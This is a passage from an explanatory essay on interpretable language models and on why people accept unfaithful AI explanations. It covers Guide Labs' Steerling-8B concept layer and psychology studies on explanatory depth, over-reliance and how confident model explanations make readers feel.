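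The names can still be misleading. During training, the network may learn to encode extra information in a concept's score because this improves its predictions. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a concept labelled "sports" that also encodes gender. Changing its score would have exactly the predicted effect on the output, but the label would describe only part of what the score meant.

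### Steerling-8B

Madsen and colleagues work for Guide Labs, a company that has built a language model around this idea. One of them, Julius Adebayo, also led the study that tested saliency maps on randomised networks. The model, Steerling-8B, has about eight billion parameters and learned partly by filling in hidden words. Guide Labs first built a program to label over a trillion words and word pieces of training text, using 33,732 labels, mostly for topics and a few for things such as tone.

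The concept layer sits between the main network and the final step that chooses words. It splits the network's last activation, h, into three parts:

h = k + u + ε

Here k is a weighted sum of the named concepts, u is a weighted sum of unnamed concepts that the model learned for itself, and ε is the remainder. The final step is linear, so the score for any candidate word y splits in the same way:

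score(y) = k·w_y + u·w_y + ε·w_y

where w_y is the list of weights for that word. Suppose "goalkeeper" gets a score of 6, with 3.5 from named concepts, 2 from unnamed ones and 0.5 from the remainder. A reader could see that the concept "football" supplied 2.8 of the 3.5. An engineer could turn that concept off and know that the word's score would fall by exactly 2.8 at that step. No probe or sparse autoencoder guarantees this on an ordinary model.

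However, the parts would add up exactly even if the named concepts contributed nothing, because the remainder is defined as whatever the concepts leave out. The layer is informative only if named concepts account for a large share of each score and their names are accurate. To encourage this, Guide Labs designed the training to randomly remove the remainder, so that the model can't depend on it, and to penalise unnamed concepts that duplicate named ones.

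Madsen and colleagues measured the concept layer's effect on performance by training models of many sizes with and without it, using amounts of computing that varied about a thousandfold. The layer reduced performance by a small amount that did not change with scale. Steerling-8B's average benchmark score was also within about 10% of the scores of similarly sized open models that had used two to 16 times as much computing.

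Comparing models with and without the layer gives better evidence of how much performance is lost by making a model readable than the 10% gap does. That gap also reflects differences in computing, data and design, so it could overstate or understate the loss. But both results come from a company reporting on its own product, and the company also chose the measures by which its models became easier to interpret as they grew. The leading models are far larger than Steerling-8B, so the claim that the loss stays fixed is an extrapolation for them.

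Guide Labs also asked eight annotators to rate how well various concept names fitted lists of words typical of each concept. The company's automatically generated names averaged 3.98 out of 5, compared with 3.50 for names that other people had written and 2.72 or less for deliberately wrong ones. The result is encouraging, but the test covered only 34 concepts. It also measured whether the names fit the labelled text, which doesn't establish that the trained model uses each concept in the same sense.

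Madsen and colleagues do not claim that people can understand the whole model. The concept layer contains about 4% of its parameters, and the network that decides which concepts are active is as opaque as any other. Unnamed concepts also far outnumber named ones. Suppose a lender used such a model to assess letters from loan applicants. The model's report might list the concept "missed payments" as the main cause of a refusal, but the applicant would not learn why the network had found that concept in her letter. If an unnamed concept correlated with her neighbourhood, the report would show its contribution as an unlabelled number.

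## Why do people accept explanations that are not faithful?

Most unfaithful explanations have no visible gap like the unlabelled number in a loan refusal, which shows the applicant that something is missing. Readers must therefore notice for themselves that they haven't understood the model. Psychologists have found that people are bad at noticing when they don't understand how something works, even with everyday objects such as zips and refrigerators.

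### The illusion of explanatory depth

In 2002, the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil asked volunteers how well they understood 48 things, such as a zip and a can opener. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes the procedure. The volunteers learned a seven-point scale from examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding, then rated all the items. They next wrote step-by-step explanations of how four of the items work, answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, and read an expert's account. When they rated their understanding again, their scores were lower. Rozenblit and Keil called this the illusion of explanatory depth. People overestimated their knowledge of mechanisms more than their knowledge of capital cities, film plots or how to cook pasta.

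People probably accept unfaithful explanations partly because they confuse knowing how to use a thing with knowing how it works. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* gives the example of someone who asks "How does this work?" while pairing a phone with a speaker and wants instructions, not an account of radio waves. People who can name the main parts of a device also tend to assume they understand the whole. A feature attribution could easily encourage that mistake because it lists parts with a number beside each.

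The drop in ratings may not be entirely due to people discovering gaps in their knowledge of a particular device. *Broad effects of shallow understanding* (Meyers, Gretton and colleagues, 2023) found that people who had tried to explain a zip also lowered their ratings of how well they understood how snow forms. In an experiment with 327 people, some copied out an irrelevant paragraph instead of giving an explanation, and their ratings fell about half as much as the ratings of those who explained. Some of the usual effect therefore comes from asking the same question twice, and some may reflect a general loss of confidence.

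### Judges, radiologists and algorithms

*The Human Black-Box* (Bonezzi, Ostinelli and Melzner, 2022) compared people's understanding of human and algorithmic decisions in three online experiments with about 400 people each. Every participant read about either a person or an algorithm doing a job, with no information about how the decision was made. Half rated their understanding from 1 to 7 straight away, and the other half first tried to explain the process in detail. The table gives the average ratings.

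| Who makes the decision | Rating without explaining first | Rating after trying to explain |
|---|---|---|
| Judge assessing the risk of reoffending | 5.35 | 3.22 |
| Algorithm doing the same | 3.96 | 3.03 |
| Recruiter assessing video interviews | 5.92 | 3.74 |
| Algorithm doing the same | 4.15 | 2.94 |
| Radiologist diagnosing arthritis | 4.69 | 2.94 |
| Algorithm doing the same | 3.17 | 2.61 |

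Different people gave the ratings in the two columns, so repeated questioning can't explain the drop. The drop was about one point larger for the human in each case. Ratings varied widely between individuals, and this extra drop accounted for only 2% to 3% of the variation that the other factors left unexplained.

Bonezzi and his colleagues think that people imagine how they would do the job themselves and assume that the professional does it the same way. In a further experiment with 400 people, they told some participants that ordinary people find it easy to judge a defendant's risk, and told others that it is very difficult. Among those told it was easy, ratings for the judge fell by 1.38 points after the attempt to explain, compared with 0.72 for the algorithm (an effect size of *d* = 0.38, usually considered small to medium). Among the others, ratings for the judge did not fall more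 than those for the algorithm. In another experiment, people who first wrote about how they differed from a radiologist had a much smaller illusion about the radiologist, while the illusion about the algorithm hardly changed.

These results give some support to the charge that people hold algorithms to a double standard. Bonezzi and colleagues did not test conversational models, but if people project their own thinking onto whatever seems similar to them, they may do it more with a model that writes in the first person than with a risk score. MIT's *Large language models don't behave like people* reports related work by Keyon Vafa, Ashesh Rambachan and Sendhil Mullainathan, who argue that people form beliefs about what a language model knows much as they do about a friend. Someone who hears a friend correct people's grammar will expect her to write good sentences too, but a model's abilities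 may not go together in the same way.

### Explanations that raise confidence

Participants in those experiments had no explanation of the algorithm. Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021), in *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, gave people SHAP values and tested how much they understood. These participants played private lenders on a website, where a model of 100 decision trees used seven facts about each borrower to predict the risk of default.

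The main group was 107 online participants. They first studied a table of 16 loan requests and the model's predictions, then a version with each fact shaded red or blue according to its SHAP value. They then described in writing how the model worked, answered eight questions about what it would predict, and saw their results. After every stage, they rated their understanding from 1 to 7. The average rating was 4.33 before they saw any SHAP values and 4.75 afterwards. It stayed above 4.6 after they wrote their descriptions and after they took the test, then fell to 3.64 when they saw their results. On average, they had answered 2.66 of the eight questions correctly, compared with the 1.86 expected from guessing.

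Another 40 people did the tasks under a moderator's supervision, without the first stage. They spent more than twice as long exploring the explanations as the online group, and their ratings fell from 4.60 to 3.95 as soon as they had to put their understanding into words. The online group may not have tried hard enough to discover what they didn't know.

The study had no control group, but the online ratings barely changed over two repetitions before the results appeared, so repetition alone is unlikely to have caused the final drop. A bigger weakness is that nobody took the test before seeing the SHAP values. People may have learned something from the values, in which case part of the initial rise in confidence was justified.

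Six of the supervised participants thought aloud as they worked. They understood individual loans fairly well but had trouble telling which patterns held generally. Some assumed that a fact always pushed the prediction in the same direction, and called the model illogical when they found an exception. So a correct attribution for one loan can still leave a reader with a false idea of how the model works.

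### Accepting right and wrong advice

This false confidence would matter less if explanations still helped people make better decisions, but the early evidence that they do is weaker than it seemed. In one study, people trying to spot fake hotel reviews were right 51% of the time alone and 75% with a model's help. The model alone was right 87% of the time, so people would have done better to copy its answers.

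In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) therefore chose tasks on which people and the model were about equally accurate. They recruited 1,626 online workers to judge whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or to answer logic questions from a law school admission test. After screening, about 100 people remained in each condition. Some worked alone, some saw the model's recommendation and its confidence, and others also saw an explanation, given as highlighted words or a short argument.

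On the beer reviews, people working alone were right 82% of the time and the model 84%. People who saw the model's recommendation and confidence were right 89% of the time, and those who also saw the words behind the recommendation were right 88% of the time, which is not a significant difference. In none of the three tasks did adding an explanation significantly improve accuracy over showing the recommendation and confidence alone.

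On the beer reviews and the logic questions, explaining the recommended answer made people more accurate when the model was right and less accurate when it was wrong. Average accuracy obscured these opposite effects. The model was right on 42 of the 50 beer reviews, so a gain of one percentage point on those would cancel a loss of about five points on the other eight. An organisation that measured only overall accuracy could easily miss that its staff had become worse at catching the model's errors.

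The book reviews were an exception, as explanations there made people about 5% more accurate on the model's mistakes than the confidence figure alone did. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most people could spot these mistakes unaided, and that seeing a few obvious ones taught them to be careful.

They also tried explaining both possible answers whenever the model's confidence was low. This made people less likely to accept the model's recommendations in those cases, but did not significantly improve their accuracy. Someone who rightly doubts a recommendation still has to work out the correct answer.

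Participants in the experiment apparently preferred explanations that could have been faithful only by luck. In some conditions, one of the researchers highlighted a short, convincing phrase for each side. Participants saw these phrases as the model's explanation, though the choice of phrases had nothing to do with how the model reached its answer. On the beer reviews, 53% of people found these explanations useful, compared with 38% for the ones a program had generated from the model. On the book reviews, the figures were 50% and 40%. The researchers did not plan this comparison in advance or test its significance, and the researcher's highlights did not make decisions significantly more accurate.

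Few participants seem to have been looking for faithful explanations. Among several hundred written comments on how people had used the model, 17 mentioned using an explanation to check the model's reasoning, and 29 mentioned using one to read the review faster.

### When checking is cheap

Researchers use the term over-reliance for accepting a model's advice when it is wrong. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue that people weigh the effort of checking the advice against what they stand to gain, rather than accepting it out of laziness or blind faith. If reading an explanation takes as much work as doing the task, many will skip it. On this view, explanations failed to reduce over-reliance in earlier experiments because they did not make checking easier.

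They tested this with 731 people and a set of mazes. Each maze had four possible exits, and a simulated AI recommended the right one 80% of the time. Some people saw only the recommendation, while others also saw the AI's route highlighted on the maze. When the recommendation was wrong, the route passed through a wall.

The highlighted route made no clear difference to over-reliance in small and medium mazes, but reduced it in the largest, a grid of 50 by 50 squares. Written directions ("left, up, right, up") contained the same information but worked no better than no explanation, presumably because following them through a maze is tedious. When the researchers coloured the route blue after it crossed a wall, nobody accepted a wrong answer, although only 15 people saw that version. In an experiment with 114 people, over-reliance was lower when a correct answer earned 50 cents than when it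 earned one cent.

Earlier researchers had reduced over-reliance by making people wait before they saw an explanation, but this also made people reject more of the correct advice. An easy check avoids that trade-off in principle, because it distinguishes good routes from bad ones.

A reader can check a route through a maze without knowing anything about the AI, just as a proof checker can check a proof. The route would be equally good evidence about the exit if the AI had guessed the exit and drawn the route afterwards. A mistake in the route shows up where it crosses a wall, but a list of SHAP values for a loan decision or a medical scan offers no similar check. These experiments therefore support giving people evidence they can check, but they don't show that people can recognise a faithful account of a model. Sarkar (2024) makes a similar distinction for language models. He calls their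 explanations "exoplanations", because they come from outside the process that produced the output, and thinks they are useful for encouraging critical thinking but not for understanding the model.

### How sure a model sounds

Readers also infer from a model's wording how likely its answer is to be right. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024), Mark Steyvers and colleagues had people read a question with a model's answer and explanation, then estimate the chance that the answer was correct. They compared these estimates with the probability that the model had assigned to the answer. In one illustration in the paper, the correct option is A, but the model chooses C, to which it assigns a probability of 46%, and a reader is 95% confident in that choice.

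Steyvers and colleagues use the term "calibration gap" for the difference between the reader's confidence and the model's. They also measured a discrimination gap, which is how much worse readers are than the model's own probabilities at telling right answers from wrong ones. According to UC Irvine (2025), where Steyvers works, people generally overestimated the models' accuracy. Longer explanations made them more confident even when the answers were no more accurate.

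The researchers then made each explanation begin with an expression of low, medium or high confidence that matched the model's probability, which narrowed both gaps. This remedy is easy to apply, but it depends on the probabilities being informative and the wording being based on them. Asking a model how sure it is may not work because, as *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026) points out, the reply is just more generated text. The model has learned how people express confidence, which is different from learning how often they are right when they do. Models' stated confidence tends to be too high and becomes less informative under distribution shift.

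### Why a good explanation is weak evidence

People have sensible reasons for trusting a coherent explanation. Suppose a teacher knows that 70% of her pupils' answers are right. Pupils who are right can explain themselves coherently 80% of the time, and pupils who are wrong can do so only 20% of the time. When she hears a coherent explanation, the odds that the answer is right are

(70/30) × (80/20) ≈ 9.3 to 1

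which is a probability of about 90%. Now suppose a language model is also right 70% of the time, but writes a coherent explanation for 98% of its right answers and 95% of its wrong ones. The odds are then

(70/30) × (98/95) ≈ 2.4 to 1

or about 71%. The explanation has told the reader almost nothing. If she treats the model like a pupil, she will be 90% confident in answers that are right 71% of the time. These figures are invented, but they show how a habit that works well with people can produce the kind of overconfidence that Steyvers and colleagues measured.

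The important term is the fraction on the right. It is large when a source is coherent *because* it is right, as with a pupil who can explain the method only if she has understood it. It is close to one when the source learned to write coherently whether or not it was right. A more accurate model raises the 70%, so trusting it leads to a correct answer more often, but its explanations don't necessarily make wrong answers easier to identify. In the mazes, a wrong answer never came with a route that avoided the walls, so anyone who checked the route and found it clear could be sure the answer was right.

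The same arithmetic applies if "right" is replaced with "faithful". When a language model judged from the text alone whether another model's reasoning was faithful, it did only slightly better than guessing, which suggests that the fraction is close to one there too. Choosing explanation methods by how convincing people find them probably makes this worse. Bansal and colleagues picked LIME for their reviews partly because human judges had ranked its explanations highest. That was reasonable for their purpose, but if developers generally keep the methods people find convincing, unfaithful explanations will become more convincing along with the faithful ones. Bansal and colleagues concluded that explanations should aim to inform people rather than persuade them.

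### Can a whole field be misled?

The anthropologist Lisa Messeri and the psychologist Molly Crockett argued in *Nature* in 2024 that AI tools could mislead entire research communities. They describe three illusions. Scientists may think they understand a phenomenon deeply because a model predicts it well. They may think they are exploring every promising hypothesis when they are exploring only those that suit AI tools. And they may treat a tool as neutral, although it reflects the data and choices of the people who built it. If many laboratories adopt the same tools, Messeri and Crockett expect a scientific monoculture that produces more results but less understanding.

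*Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* adds that people may accept unfaithful explanations because they tend to feel they know whatever they can easily look up. A scientist who can get a fluent answer from a model in seconds may feel that she understood the matter all along.

One reply is that this problem predates AI tools. *The Illusion of Depth of Understanding* (2009) argued that scientists may overrate their own explanations, as Rozenblit and Keil's volunteers did. *The Flatland Fallacy* similarly argues that psychologists may accept a simple theory of a complicated behaviour because it gives them a feeling of understanding. Giving up AI tools would not solve either problem.

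Keil's later *Folkscience* (Keil, 2003) offers a different reply, accepting that people understand the world in much less detail than they think but noting that they can also judge and rely on other people's expertise. This is a good defence of ordinary science, but it faces Koskinen's objection that nobody fully understands an opaque model. Messeri and Crockett's worry is most serious where every specialist relies on the same model and each assumes that the others know why it works.

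They warn about what could happen, drawing largely on psychological findings about individuals, but they do not measure how often research communities are misled. Some scientists clearly can distinguish having a result from understanding it, as Henry Yuen did with the proof he had yet to digest. Researchers who are less sure they can do this could use Chromik's test by writing down what their model will predict for some new cases before they run it.
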